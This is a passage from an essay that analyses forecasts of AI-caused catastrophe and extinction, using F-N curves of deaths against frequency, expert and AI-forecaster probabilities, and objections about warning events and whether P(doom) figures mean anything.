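A chatbot that invents a refund policy has little in common with an AI system that helps somebody release a pathogen. If small and large events have different causes, the true curve could have almost any shape. It could become steeper for larger events, because people live far apart and governments would fight back. It could also become flatter, because a system able to kill a tenth of humanity despite resistance might be able to kill everyone else. Under the mixed forecasts of 5% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, three in five catastrophes would end in extinction.

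Someone who thinks the largest events dominate can accept all this, because the 16 million expected deaths come from one probability and one death toll and don't depend on the curve between small incidents and large ones. But they must then give up hope of learning about catastrophes from small incidents, and they no longer need the F-N curve, since its slope doesn't support their conclusion.

Another objection is that small disasters lead to safeguards. Some of the experts on the forecasting panel expected warning events to bring protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues estimated that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, a large reduction that still leaves more than half of the risk. The most and least worried forecasters agreed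 that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt.

The number of warnings to expect depends on the slope. With an α of 0.6, there would be about 3,500 incidents with at least 1,000 deaths for each one with at least 800 million, but only about 23 with the expert panel's α of 0.23. A flatter curve therefore gives more reason to doubt that society will learn in time. If the early incidents have different causes from the later catastrophe, society might learn the wrong lessons even from 3,500 of them.

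The most serious objection is that the calculation only repeats what the forecasters already believed. They supply a high probability of catastrophe, so catastrophes account for a high share of the expected deaths. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given a figure of 10% to 20%, says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also mocks the habit of making up a number. Beliefs also vary greatly between groups. The audience at a Harvard event gave an average of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment, while the AI researchers' mean was 16.2% on a slightly different question.

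The conclusion depends less on the exact number than this suggests. Suppose AI incidents short of a catastrophe kill 1,000 people a year until 2050. Catastrophes would then account for most of the expected deaths if their probability exceeded 0.003%, and the experts' 2% is about 650 times that. If ordinary incidents killed 100,000 people a year, the threshold would be about 0.3%. The forecasters could therefore be far too pessimistic and still be right that catastrophes account for most expected deaths. The calculation is no answer to the objection that their numbers contain no information at all.

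Koessler and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that companies already decide what risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model. Without a stated probability, companies still make that decision, but the assumption behind it stays hidden. A critic can agree and still prefer to base the decision on measurable things, such as a model's capabilities.

AI forecasters may eventually help estimate this risk. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this extends to other kinds of questions. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, three times the experts' figure. The four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and may partly reflect the views of the same people.

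Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. The expert panel's answers imply about a 31% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035. The outcomes of several such forecasts could show whether the forecasters exaggerate the risk. But they would test only the left-hand end of the curve, and a forecaster who is accurate there could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about events that kill 800 million people.
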